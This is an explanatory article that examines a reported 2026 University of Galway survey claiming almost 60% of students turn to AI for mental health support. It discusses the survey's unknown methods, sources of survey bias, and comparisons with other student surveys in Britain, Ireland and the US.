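# The 2026 Galway student survey on using AI for mental health support

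## What the Galway survey reported

In September 2026, Student Independent News (SIN), the student newspaper of the University of Galway in Ireland, reported that almost 60% of the university's students turn to artificial intelligence for mental health support. This presumably means chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply to a user's messages in ordinary language. "Mental health support" can mean anything from looking up a few tips on exam nerves to confiding in a chatbot week after week as one would in a therapist.

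The figure, the newspaper and the month are the only certain facts about this survey. Student Independent News's (SIN's) own account of it is hard to trace. SIN's front page had no story about AI and mental health on 21 September. The story may be deeper in the website or on the paper's social media accounts, or SIN may have published it later that month. No other news outlet appears to have reported the survey.

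That leaves a good deal unknown:

- who ran the survey
- the question as students read it, and the answers they could choose from
- the stretch of time it asked about, which might be the past month or a student's whole life
- how many students answered, and how they came to take part
- the dates on which it was open
- the exact percentage behind "almost 60%"
- anything else it asked, such as which chatbots students used, how often, and whether it did them any good
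- whether students, the Students' Union or the university's counselling service commented on the result

SIN may have run the survey itself, but it also reports other people's research. Its story on student living costs drew on research by Switcher.ie, a price-comparison website. SIN has also run material under the Students' Union's byline, including a set of interviews with candidates in the Galway West by-election. So the survey could also be the union's, a lecturer's or a company's.

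The number of respondents matters just as much. Thirty students out of 51 is 58.8%, and so is 3,000 out of 5,100. A headline writer could fairly call either result "almost 60%", but the smaller survey would be much weaker evidence about the campus. Even the larger one could mislead if the students who chose to answer were mostly those with an experience to report. Surveys at other universities cannot fill these gaps, because each has its own question and its own respondents.

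The Galway survey is likely to be confused with a separate poll from the insurer Laya Healthcare, which produced a similar number in the same month. Kitson (2026), in *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice*, reported the poll's figure of 61% for people in Ireland. Wilson, in *'Horrendous stories'* for the radio station Newstalk, rounded it to 60%.

### SIN and the University of Galway

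SIN belongs to the University of Galway Students' Union, despite the "Independent" in its name. The *SIN Newspaper* page of the union's 2023 annual report lists an editor, a deputy and a team of section editors, and describes volunteer writers from courses such as law, commerce and journalism. The union also recruits the editor, and was advertising the job in October 2025.

The paper published 12 fortnightly issues in 2022–23. More recently it has come out monthly during the academic year, with a break at Christmas, according to University of Galway Societies' *Students Union* page. It has been online since the Covid pandemic, apart from one printed "Time Capsule" edition in April 2023. The University of Galway recommends it to students for experience in journalism, photography and design.

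None of this counts against the figure. Student journalists can run a careful survey, and they have easier access to students than any polling company. But the paper's name doesn't show how careful this survey was. The union's involvement also makes it worth asking who was behind the survey, since a students' union campaigns for student services and a high number would help its case. There is no sign that the union commissioned the survey or shaped the result. Readers can ask SIN's editor about this, along with the other questions listed above.

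The university was called NUI Galway until 2022, and SIN's website still uses the old name. Its student body seems to have grown slightly since then, judging by round figures. *Student Health Strategies*, an advice article for SIN (Srinivasaragavan, 2022), put it at over 18,000. A case study from the Higher Education Authority, the state body that oversees Irish universities, described a student services programme as reaching more than 19,000 students in the 2023–24 academic year (HEA, 2024). In July 2026, the local radio report *New University of Galway SU President takes office today*, from Galway Bay FM, said the incoming president represents over 20,000 students.

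If the headline figure of 60 per cent holds for the whole campus of 20,000, it represents roughly 12,000 people. The survey covered only those who answered it, and whether the figure applies to everyone else depends on how they came to take part.

### Two kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that answers questions on any subject and was not built as a health service. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types, then trained further to give useful answers. A student can use the same chatbot to fix a bibliography and to talk about a panic attack.

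Richard Lachman, a professor who specialises in AI and ethics, thinks students should not use it for that second purpose. In Toronto Metropolitan University's *Should you use ChatGPT for mental health?* (2025), he explains that the training text comes from all over the internet, so a piece of advice might come from a mental health textbook or from Reddit comments. The user has no easy way to tell which.

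Purpose-built mental health chatbots, such as the app Wysa, are designed to deliver psychological support, and researchers have clinically tested some of them. *AI and Mental Health*, a counselling page from Grand Valley State University in the US, says people use such tools to track their moods, learn ways of coping, and work through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Harvard's graduate school of arts and sciences notes that clinical research has found purpose-built tools effective for mild to moderate concerns. Such findings apply to the products tested and do not automatically extend to ChatGPT.

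In everyday talk, people group general chatbots such as ChatGPT with mental health apps such as Wysa. Grand Valley State University names both in the same sentence and lists the same uses for them, and students filling in a questionnaire might also group them together. A student can also ask ChatGPT for a cognitive behavioural exercise and get something much like the one in an app. If the Galway question mentioned only "AI", users of either could have answered yes. The 60% may largely reflect ChatGPT use, but the headline alone is not enough to establish that.

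Galway students also have a university chatbot, Cara, which the university introduced when it was still NUI Galway, working with ChatSpace, a technology firm from nearby Oranmore. According to Galway Bay FM's *NUIG becomes first university nationwide to introduce AI student support*, Cara was there to answer thousands of frequently asked questions at any hour and to put students in contact with staff. It was a general information service rather than a mental health chatbot, but in the HEA case study the university placed it under the heading "Listen" in a programme aligned with the national framework on mental health and suicide prevention. A student who asks Cara how to see a counsellor has literally used AI to get mental health support. Few people reading the headline would think of that kind of use, and the survey probably wasn't meant to count it, but a loosely worded question would cover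 it.

### What "mental health support" can mean

University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that participants used AI for advice when they were distressed, to understand their own mental health, and as a personal therapist or coach. A request for advice may take only two minutes, while using AI as a therapist or coach suggests returning over several weeks with the same troubles and expecting to make progress.

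People in Ireland use chatbots in equally varied ways. The Irish Times' *‘It’s just there on your phone’* (2026) found that some use one as a stopgap when they cannot get care, while others use one as a supplement or a way to reflect. For vulnerable people, it can become something like a relationship. The newspaper also found long-standing therapy patients who talk to ChatGPT between sessions. The phrase "turn to AI" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that students have turned away from people. Some have, but others are already seeing a counsellor or working up to it. University of Surrey's *AI and Mental Health*, a guidance page for students, suggests that a chatbot may help someone prepare for counselling but rules it out as a replacement.

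Three invented students give an idea of the distances involved.

The night before an exam, one student cannot sleep and asks ChatGPT how to calm down. It suggests a breathing exercise and advises against more coffee. She tries the exercise, closes the app and never raises the subject again. A web search or a leaflet from the health centre would have served the same purpose.

Another student has just broken up with his girlfriend. He spends several evenings going over it with a chatbot, asking whether he was at fault and rehearsing what he will say when he next sees her. This kind of rehearsal seems common. Harvard GSAS cites a survey in which about 40% of students said they use AI to practise skills such as approaching a conflict. It is debatable whether his conversations count as mental health support, and he might describe them as talking to a friend or thinking aloud.

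The last student tells a chatbot at three in the morning that she does not want to go on living. It might urge her to contact a helpline. In *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, Casey (2026) reported for the Irish Examiner that chatbots are sending more young people to the messaging service run by spunout.ie, an Irish youth service, and that they arrive in greater distress. Staff need longer to calm them down, and call the emergency services when they cannot.

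All three students could truthfully say they had used AI for mental health support, so a simple percentage would count them alike. A counselling service would treat them differently, because the student with exam nerves probably needs nothing from it, while the student in crisis needs a person at once. A campus where 60% of students had used AI for something like exam nerves would have little to worry about, but even a small fraction using it in a crisis would be alarming. The headline percentage does not show how many students are in each group.

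The survey could also have undercounted. The exam-stress student might answer no because she thinks mental health only concerns people who are ill. Many others define the term differently. In her 2022 article for SIN, Srinivasaragavan listed stress, along with anxiety and depression, as an example of a mental illness that students could have, although stress on its own is not usually a diagnosis. If the survey did not define mental health, respondents had to use their own definitions, and two students with identical habits could have given different answers.

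Small changes in the wording of a question can noticeably change the result. In its advice to students on using AI for mental health, the University of Edinburgh cites a 2026 study led by Bournemouth University in which 41% of UK participants were willing to seek out generative AI as a mental health adviser, and 53% as a friend. Those percentages measure willingness, not use, so they can't be used to check the Galway figure. But the student with the break-up could have had either role in mind, and if he thought of the AI as a friend, a question about advisers might not have counted him.

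## How to judge the 60% figure

The people who ran the Galway survey could easily supply the missing details of its method. Until they do, readers can work out how much each missing detail might change the 60% figure.

### What the question counted

Chat logs give some idea of how much the definition of mental health support affects the result. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. A strict definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, covered 0.21% of them. A loose definition, which included anything that touched on mental health, covered 4.90%, or 23 times as many. When the researchers checked the sorting against human readers, about a third of the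 conversations the model had flagged were about something else. Cutting the loose count by a third would still leave it about 15 times the strict one.

Those are shares of conversations, not people, so they can't be compared with the Galway figure. But the same pattern appears among people. Waterman (2026) reports in *One in four students use AI for mental health support* that one student in four in a University of Bath survey had used AI for some kind of mental health support, but only 8.6% saw it as a personal therapist or coach. If the Galway question was broad, the 60% could include a similarly small group who see AI that way.

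The material around a question can also change people's answers. In *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media*, the European Survey Research Association's committee (ESRA Committee, 2026) gives the example that people asked about earthquake aid are more likely to support it if they have just read about the devastation than if they have just read about corruption in local aid organisations. Placing a question about chatbots under an article on counselling waiting lists might have a similar effect. The committee advises journalists to publish a result only if they can also give the exact question wording and the survey dates.

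A good survey question leaves respondents little to interpret. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, researchers named some chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked respondents whether they had ever used one. They then asked users whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health, "specifically, when feeling sad, angry, nervous, or stressed". A student who had asked a chatbot for advice about exam nerves would know to answer yes.

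The recall period is the stretch of time a question covers. The US researchers asked about "ever", whereas Bath asked about the previous six months. "Ever" gives the highest figure, because a student who tried ChatGPT once at school, two years before coming to Galway, still counts. If 10% of students talk to a chatbot about their mental health in any given month, and they are the same students every month, a question about the past six months will also give 10%. If each month's 10% is a new random sample of students, the six-month figure is 47% and the twelve-month figure is 72%. Real habits presumably fall somewhere in between. So a lifetime figure of 60% would be compatible with quite a small number of students doing this in any one week, which is the number a counselling service would want. The US researchers addressed this by also asking how often people did it, with answers from "hardly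 ever" to "daily or almost daily".

The meaning of the 60% figure also depends on its denominator, the group that the percentage describes. "60% of students" and "60% of students who use AI" are easy to mix up in a headline. If 80% of students used AI, 60% of those users would be 48% of the student body. If the question went only to students who had looked for help with their mental health, and they were a third of the student body, 60% of them would be 20% of all students.

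Published figures vary a good deal depending on who is surveyed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a US survey in which 49% of adults with a past or present mental health condition had used a language model for mental health support. In two larger samples of US adults, the figures were 24% and 35%. A survey that mostly reached students who were already struggling could therefore give a high figure even if the responses were counted correctly.

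A percentage also depends on whether the denominator includes students who quit the survey partway through. For *Sexual Violence Among Higher Education Students in the United Kingdom*, Steele, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2023) received 1,600 responses from Oxford students, but only 1,318 answered any question on sexual violence. The 270 who reported a sexual assault in the past year are 20.5% of the smaller group and 16.9% of the larger. Steele and colleagues state which group they used, and SIN's readers need to know which one the 60% figure is based on.

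### Who was invited

The safest way to survey a campus is to pick names at random from a list of everyone on it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) contrasts this kind of sample with those that people opt into, such as online panels or respondents found through social media and personal networks. A link on SIN's social media accounts would produce an opt-in, or self-selected, sample. An email to every student would too, although it would at least give everyone the same opportunity to take part.

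Where the link appeared also matters, because followers of a student newspaper may be more engaged in campus life than other students, and followers of a mental health society have an interest in the topic. Because the link was open, it is also hard to be sure that everyone who answered was a Galway student.

The ESRA Committee wants journalists to get four facts before they report any survey: who could have been in the sample, how the researchers selected people, how many they invited and how many took part. If the organisation behind the survey can't give all four, the committee advises journalists not to report the result. That rule was written with political opinion polls in mind and is strict enough to rule out a lot of harmless student journalism, but the four questions are still good ones to send to SIN.

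### Who answered

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. If SIN or another organiser posted an open link, nobody knows how many students saw it, so the response rate can't be calculated. If the organiser emailed the whole campus, the rate is easy to calculate and probably low.

A low response rate biases the results only if the students who answered differ from those who didn't on what the survey measures. This is called non-response bias. For example, students who have confided in ChatGPT may be more likely to answer a survey about AI and mental health than students who have never considered doing so.

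On a hypothetical campus of 700 students, 300 use AI for mental health support and 400 do not, so the true share is 43%. Everyone gets the survey, but only 60 of the users (one in five) and 40 of the non-users (one in ten) answer it. The newspaper receives 100 replies and reports that 60% of students use AI for mental health support.

In general, let p be the true share of users and let users be r times as likely to answer as non-users. Then:

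observed share = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The top of the fraction stands for the users who answer and the bottom for everyone who answers. To go the other way, from an observed share s to the true one, the formula becomes:

true share = s / (s + r(1 − s))

If users are twice as likely as non-users to answer the survey (r = 2), an observed 60% corresponds to a true share of 43%. The true share is 33% if they are three times as likely to answer (r = 3) and 75% if they are half as likely (r = 0.5). These figures only illustrate the effect, because nobody knows r for Galway. The formula doesn't include the number of respondents, so the bias would be just as large with 10,000 replies as with 100.

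Research on mental health surveys is mixed on which way r usually goes. *Characteristics of participants and nonparticipants in a population based diagnostic survey*, a Norwegian study, linked survey invitations to patient registries and found that people who had been in contact with health services about a mental health problem were more likely to take part. The Australian study *Mental health-related knowledge, attitudes and behaviours in a cross-sectional sample*, which had a response rate of 7%, warns that voluntary surveys on mental health may attract students with personal experience of mental illness. But *A review of excluded groups and non-response in population-based mental health surveys* found no consistent relationship. In one Scandinavian survey, for example, people with previous psychiatric diagnoses were less likely to take part.

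All of that concerns mental health, not AI. The two are connected, since Bath found the highest AI use among students with very low wellbeing, but r could also depend on how students feel about chatbots. Students who strongly like or dislike them may be more likely to respond. For a survey with an announced topic, an r somewhat above 1 seems the better guess, though it is only a guess. If it is right, the 60% figure is too high.

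A more cautious approach is to assume nothing at all about the students who stayed silent. The lowest possible true share is then the one in which no non-respondent uses AI for support, and the highest is the one in which they all do. These are the worst-case bounds. For an observed 60% they depend only on the response rate:

| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
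| 5% | 3% | 98% |
| 10% | 6% | 96% |
| 30% | 18% | 88% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 80% | 48% | 68% |

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who did not answer. Steele and colleagues calculated these bounds for their Oxford survey, which went to all 25,820 students and drew responses from about 6%. Their 20.5% figure for sexual assault became a range from 1.0% to 95.9%.

Neither end of such a range is plausible. It would be very odd, for example, if none of the Galway students who didn't reply had ever asked a chatbot about stress. But the bounds show how much a headline figure depends on an assumption about non-respondents. Steele and colleagues also tried milder assumptions, in which the rate among non-respondents was 5, 10 or 15 percentage points above or below the rate among respondents. With a response rate of 10% and a gap of 15 points, an observed 60% would mean a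 true share of 46.5% or 73.5%. For most purposes that range is more useful, provided the reader remembers that the 15-point gap is itself an assumption.

### How many answered

Newspapers often print a margin of error, which is the range of chance variation around a percentage from a random sample. The usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed share and n is the number of respondents. The square root gives the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true figure, and about 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. For 60%, p(1 − p) is 0.24. With 50 respondents the margin is about ±14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. The margin is ±10 points with 100 respondents and ±5 with 400, because halving it takes four times as many people.

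A survey of 50 students would be weak evidence even if they had been chosen at random. A survey of 5,000 would not necessarily be strong evidence either, because the margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and a self-selected sample is not random. AAPOR (2016) notes that even when a survey begins with a random sample, the classical margin of error is often too small, because non-response and weighting violate the formula's assumptions.

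Professional bodies differ slightly on how to report precision for opt-in samples. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR as calling a margin of sampling error for such a sample "misleading". Since 2015, however, AAPOR's code has allowed researchers to give a measure of precision if they describe the model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. They may also give none. The ESRA Committee considers standard margins impossible to calculate for these samples and adds that more respondents may just magnify the bias. None of this guidance allows a social media poll to report "±3%" without explanation. If SIN's article does so, the margin shouldn't reassure readers unless the students were a random sample.

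Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a margin that includes non-response. They combine the largest possible chance error with the largest possible bias:

total margin of error = ½ × √(R²/N + (1 − R)²)

R is the response rate and N the number of respondents. With 400 replies at a response rate of 10%, the ordinary margin is ±5 points and the total margin is ±45. Ten times as many replies at the same response rate would shrink the R²/N part to almost nothing but leave the total at ±45, because the other part does not depend on N. The total margin applies to a slightly different estimate, the midpoint of the worst-case bounds, which here would be 51% rather than 60%.

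Dominitz and Manski developed this formula for election polls. One of their examples is a 2024 *New York Times* poll with 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4% and a published margin of error of 2.8 points. Their formula gives a margin of about 49 points. Pollsters would object that they know a lot about the people who don't answer, such as their age and where they live, and that assuming total ignorance discards this information. Dominitz and Manski accept that partial knowledge can narrow the range, but they want pollsters to state their assumptions. A student newspaper will usually know much less about its non-respondents than a national pollster does.

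### Careless and invented answers

Fraudulent respondents can also make a survey go wrong, as happened recently with a large British one. In 2024 the polling company YouGov surveyed 13,146 adults for the Bible Society, as CNN's Christopher Lamb reported. The results seemed to show a religious revival among the young. Churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds had apparently risen from 4% to 16% in six years, according to the magazine Premier Christianity. YouGov later re-examined the data and found fraudulent respondents, particularly in the groups the survey had focused on. It apologised, and the Bible Society withdrew its report.

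NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 4% of adults under 35 attended a Christian service every week, based on the 4,468 respondents to the 2025 British Social Attitudes survey. That share had stayed between 3% and 5% since 2017. This survey was better than the larger one because its researchers chose the addresses at random.

People who fill in online surveys for money have a reason to rush and to say yes, since a yes often qualifies them for more questions and another payment. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, with 11,114 people from an opt-in source. He asked them four questions to which a yes was almost certainly false, and 18% said yes to at least one. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media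 platform that does not exist.

The problem was worse among respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29. Of these, 10% said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, compared with 7% of all respondents. Mercer thinks many of these respondents were lying about their age, perhaps because researchers are keen to hear from young people.

Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of respondents who habitually answer yes to 1%. Matching names to voter records made things worse, because many honest respondents had declined to give their names.

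AI has made it easier to cheat on online surveys. Langer cites a 2026 study of several online panels that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases, and in 41% on one panel.

How far false answers are a concern in the Galway survey depends on where the respondents came from. If a company bought answers from an online panel, the concern applies in full. If SIN emailed students and offered nothing in return, hardly anyone had a reason to cheat. A prize draw might have tempted some to enter twice. In any case, a few false answers would not change a figure as high as 60% much. If a tenth of the replies were automatic yeses, the share among the genuine replies would be about 56%. False answers distort figures for rare behaviour much more. If 3% of genuine respondents had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, the same proportion of automatic yeses would raise the result to almost 13%. Pew Research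 Center likewise warns in its *Q&A* that opt-in polls go wrong on uncommon behaviour, but says they can still do well on the views of all adults about a familiar topic. If the Galway survey also asked about crises or daily use, those results deserve more suspicion than the 60%.

### A better survey

The university or the Students' Union could settle most of these doubts with a new survey. Almost 4,000 students at the university answered an earlier mental health survey during the Covid pandemic, according to the Irish Examiner's *Survey reveals impact of Covid-19 on college students*.

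The questionnaire should ask separately about each kind of use: looking up information about stress, asking for advice when upset, talking through a relationship, returning to a chatbot regularly as one would to a therapist, and turning to one in a crisis. Every item should cover the same period, ideally six months to make the results easier to compare with Bath's. A question on frequency would distinguish students who tried it once from regular users. All students, including those who never use AI, should get these questions so that the denominator is all students. General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built mental health chatbots need separate items, with examples of each. Including one invented app in the list would help identify people who tick everything.

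The invitation should describe a survey of student life and leave AI and mental health out of the title. The Australian researchers whose survey had a 7% response rate thought its broad focus had reduced its appeal to students with a personal interest in mental health. A general title would bring r closer to 1.

The organisers would need the student register to get a random sample. The university holds the register, so it would probably have to draw the names and send the invitations itself. Each student should get a single-use personal link, which keeps out repeat entries and people who weren't invited.

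The number of answers needed comes from turning the margin of error around:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (margin)²

Estimating a share of 60% with a margin of ±5 points requires 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370 completed answers. If the organisers don't want to assume a result near 60%, they can use 50%, which requires the largest sample, and aim for 385. The size of the campus hardly matters, since adjusting for a population of 20,000 lowers the 370 by only about seven. But 370 answers are enough only for the campus as a whole. If 5% of respondents reported using a chatbot in a crisis, that would be 18 or 19 people, too few to compare first-years with postgraduates.

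*Towards a health promoting university*, an Australian study with a 28% response rate, gives the typical rate for university student surveys as around 12%. At that rate, the Galway organisers would have to invite about 3,100 students to get 370 responses. The same study lists response rates from an international survey of first-year students, which ranged from 7.0% in Australia to 79.3% in Mexico, with 17.0% in Northern Ireland.

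Pursuing replies from a smaller group is a better use of effort than emailing all 20,000 students. If 6% of the whole campus answered, the survey would have 1,200 respondents and, for an observed 60%, worst-case bounds of 4% and 98%. If the organisers invited 1,000 students and persuaded 40% to answer, they would have only 400 respondents, but the bounds would narrow to 24% and 84%. Reaching 40% would take work. The Oxford team sent three reminders over two months, advertised the survey through the colleges and the student government, and offered iPads and vouchers as prizes, but only about 6% responded. Their questionnaire took 15 minutes and covered a painful subject. A shorter one might do better, and personal contact from class representatives could help.

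Weighting means counting some answers more heavily, once they are in, so that the sample matches the student body on things the university already knows, such as gender, level of study and nationality. At Oxford, weighting reduced women's share of the sample from 58.6% to 48.3%, and the estimate for sexual assault fell from 20.5% to 17.7%. Weighting can correct for too many women or too few postgraduates, but it can't correct the bias that arises if women who use chatbots are keener to answer than women who don't. The organisers should publish the result with and without weights, alongside the response rate and the full questionnaire.

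Some students will be in distress when they open the survey, and a question about crises may make it worse. Steele and colleagues gave respondents a list of sources of support before, during and after the questionnaire, and let them skip any question or stop at any time. A Galway survey should do the same, with contact details for the university's counselling service and a crisis line on the same page as the most sensitive questions. If the survey is anonymous, nobody can follow up with a student who reports suicidal thoughts, so the student needs to see those details while answering.

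## How the figure compares with other student surveys

The best comparison for Galway is the University of Bath in England, because its survey also covered a single campus. The Bath results came out two months after Galway's. Jeffrey Lambert, a health psychologist at Bath, and his colleagues invited every student there to take part, and 2,020 responded. According to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026), 25.1% of them had used a generative AI chatbot for mental health support in the previous six months, less than half of Galway's "almost 60%".

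The 2,020 students who replied were only 9.1% of those invited, and a quarter of them used AI for mental health support. The share among all invited students could be as low as 2%, if none of the roughly 20,000 who did not reply used AI this way, or as high as 93%, if all of them did. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, because the students who did not reply would have to be very different from those who did.

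If the rate of use differed by 15 points between students who answered and those who did not, the figure for the whole campus would be 39% or 11%, depending on which group used AI more. For Bath's figure to reach 60%, about 64% of the students who did not answer would have to be users. Some may well have ignored the survey because the subject embarrassed them, but such a large difference between the two groups seems unlikely.

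The 8.6% who saw AI as a personal therapist or coach could be a share of all respondents or only of the AI users. Waterman gives it as a share of "the students responding", which would be about 174 people, or a third of the users. A share of users would be about 44 people, or 2% of respondents. The first reading fits better with a national survey of British undergraduates, described below, in which 8% had used counselling or therapy provided solely by AI.

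The University of Bath cautions that its students may not represent students across the UK. Lambert's team is now extending the research to several universities.

### An older American figure

The Healthy Minds Study is an annual online survey of mental health among US college students. In 2024–25, 896 students also answered questions about AI. Cindy Liu, a psychologist at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, and her colleagues analysed the 675 with complete data. About 18% of them had used AI for mental health, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health*.

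The analysis excluded 221 students with incomplete data, a quarter of those who answered the AI questions. Counting all of them as non-users would lower the 18% figure to about 14%, and counting them all as users would raise it to 38%. This range doesn't account for students who never opened the survey.

All 896 students came from two institutions. Fordham University, where one of Liu's co-authors teaches, describes them as an art and design school and a large public university. Two institutions can't support a figure for "the general college student population", especially when one is as unusual as an art school, but Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* presents the 18% as one.

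The data are also old for this subject. The students answered more than a year before SIN reported the Galway survey, and use of AI for mental health support has probably grown since. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reported a figure of 13.1%, while a later survey reported in ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* found about 20%. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a study by Rackoff and colleagues from early 2024, in which only 5% of 428 US students had sought such support from a chatbot. The surveys used different samples and probably different wording, so their figures don't reliably measure growth, but they are a good reason not to use the 18% as an estimate for autumn 2026.

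### National surveys in Ireland and Britain

There doesn't seem to be an Irish figure with a published method to check Galway's against, although that would be the most natural comparison. The closest survey is by the national students' union, Aontas na Mac Léinn in Éirinn (2026), and Ulster University, which surveyed 904 students across the island in autumn 2025. Its questions covered gambling, substance use and mental health. The initial findings on mental health contain no result about AI, although the union plans further analysis.

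In that sample, 17.6% of students had been to on-campus counselling since coming to college. If Galway students resemble them and the 60% is right, more than three times as many have turned to AI as have seen a campus counsellor. That is possible, since students can type a question in seconds but need an appointment for counselling. About 22% of the students in the sample had nobody to talk to about personal or emotional difficulties.

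The union's experience also shows how hard it is to get a good sample. According to the HEA, its researchers found recruitment difficult because students receive so many surveys, and they had to reach them in several ways. A student newspaper would face the same problem with fewer resources.

The British *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) includes the exact question students were asked. The polling company Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The students saw a list of uses of AI and ticked those that applied to them "this academic year", which by then had lasted only about three months. The researchers weighted the answers by characteristics such as gender, year of study and type of institution.

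Fifteen per cent of students had used AI for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness. Eight per cent had used counselling or therapy provided solely by AI, and 4% had used a service provided partly by AI. Students could tick more than one of these, so the share who had used AI in at least one of these ways was between 15%, if the groups overlapped completely, and 27%, if they didn't overlap at all.

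This survey's answer options don't quite match the Galway headline figure. "Advice" might include advice unrelated to mental health, such as how to deal with a landlord, and a student who had asked ChatGPT to explain panic attacks had no obvious option to choose. But most of the questions were about coursework, so self-selection was probably less of a problem.

The research company Cibyl got a higher figure from a larger sample. In its 2026 survey of 4,637 respondents, 33% used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, according to Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026). But only 18% named a chatbot as one of the places they had turned to when they were struggling. The phrase "turn to AI" in the Galway headline sounds closer to the narrower 18% measure, but the survey question may have been closer to the broader 33% one.

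In Cibyl's results, friends, partners and colleagues were still the most common source of help, at 47%, followed by family at 40%. Chatbots, at 18%, were about level with school or university medical teams, at 19%, and slightly ahead of academic staff, at 16%.

Cibyl's sample looks rather different from the students on a campus. A fifth of the respondents had already graduated, and nearly half were over 25. Wonkhe points out that only 6% of the previous year's sample were graduates and about a quarter were over 25, so changes in Cibyl's results from one year to the next may partly reflect who answered.

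### The surveys side by side

The highest figure other than Galway's comes from *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which found that 40% of a group of first-year applied psychology students in Belgium had some experience of using chatbots for mental health support. Psychology students may be more curious than others about this use, and "some experience" could mean a single attempt.

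| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Recall period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galway, reported September 2026 | Unknown | Turning to AI for mental health support (exact question unknown) | Unknown | Almost 60% |
| Bath, published November 2026 | 2,020 students, 9.1% of those invited | Generative AI for mental health support | Six months | 25.1% |
| Cibyl, 2026 | 4,637 UK students and graduates | An AI tool to help manage mental health | Unknown | 33% |
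| Cibyl, 2026 | Same respondents | A chatbot as a place they turned to when struggling | Unknown | 18% |
| HEPI, December 2025 | 1,054 UK undergraduates | AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness | This academic year | 15% |
| HEPI, December 2025 | Same respondents | Counselling or therapy solely by AI | This academic year | 8% |
| Healthy Minds, 2024–25 | 675 students at two US institutions | AI for mental health | Unknown | 18% |
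| Belgian psychology students | First-years on one type of course | Some experience of chatbots for mental health support | Ever | 40% |
| Rackoff and colleagues, early 2024 | 428 US students | Mental health support from a chatbot | Unknown | 5% |

No other survey in the table has a figure close to Galway's 60%, and the two most recent British surveys, Bath and Cibyl, have figures between 18% and 33%. Galway students may use AI more than students elsewhere, but they would have to be very different from Bath students to explain the 35-point gap between the two surveys. Bath is the only survey in the table with a known response rate.

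A disproportionate number of distressed students among the respondents would not explain Galway's higher figure either. At Bath, students with very low wellbeing had the highest rate of use, which the university describes as "more than a third". Even if every Galway respondent had very low wellbeing, use at Bath's rate would produce a figure well below 60%.

If the 60% refers to AI users rather than all students, that would also explain little of the difference from other surveys. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 95% of UK undergraduates use AI in at least one way. If the same is true in Galway, 60% of AI users would be 57% of all students. The denominator could explain more if the question went only to students who had sought help.

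A long recall period combined with some self-selection would be enough to explain the 60% figure. Suppose that 40% of Galway students had ever tried a chatbot for mental health support, as in the Belgian group. The survey would show 60% if users were 2.25 times as likely as non-users to answer it. If the true share were Bath's 25.1%, users would have to be about 4.5 times as likely to answer, and self-selection alone seems unlikely to produce so large a difference.

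In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found published figures ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. They estimate 27% but call this an approximation, because the data sources differ so much and researchers have no standard terms for what they are counting. Their review is not limited to students, but the Galway figure of 60% falls towards the top of the range they found.

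### Distress and chatbot use

The surveys agree much more on who uses AI for support than on how many do. Students in poor mental health use it more. Bath found higher use among students with very low wellbeing and those with a declared disability. In Cibyl's survey, use was highest among respondents with low mental health, no friends or poor-quality friendships. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a similar pattern among adolescents surveyed in England. Nearly 3% had turned to chatbots for support, with much higher use among those who were vulnerable.

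Liu and her colleagues give the most detail. They reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The abstract of their paper, reprinted by Neuroscience News, gives these ratios for using AI for mental health:

- moderate depression: 2.06
- severe depression: 2.49
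- severe anxiety: 2.04
- suicidality: 1.97
- having ever had therapy: 2.21
- frequent use of AI in general: 11.42 to 12.87

An odds ratio of 2.49 means that severely depressed students had 2.49 times the odds of using AI, which is different from being 2.49 times as likely to use it. If 15% of students without depression used it, their odds would be 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 2.49 gives odds of about 0.44, or a share of about 31%, so severely depressed students would be about twice as likely to use it.

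General AI use predicted use for mental health support far more strongly than any symptom did. This is partly automatic, because the analysis counted people who never use AI among the non-users. But it also makes sense that students who already use a chatbot throughout the day for coursework would try it when they feel low. As AI becomes a routine part of studying, more students may use it for support even if their mental health stays the same.

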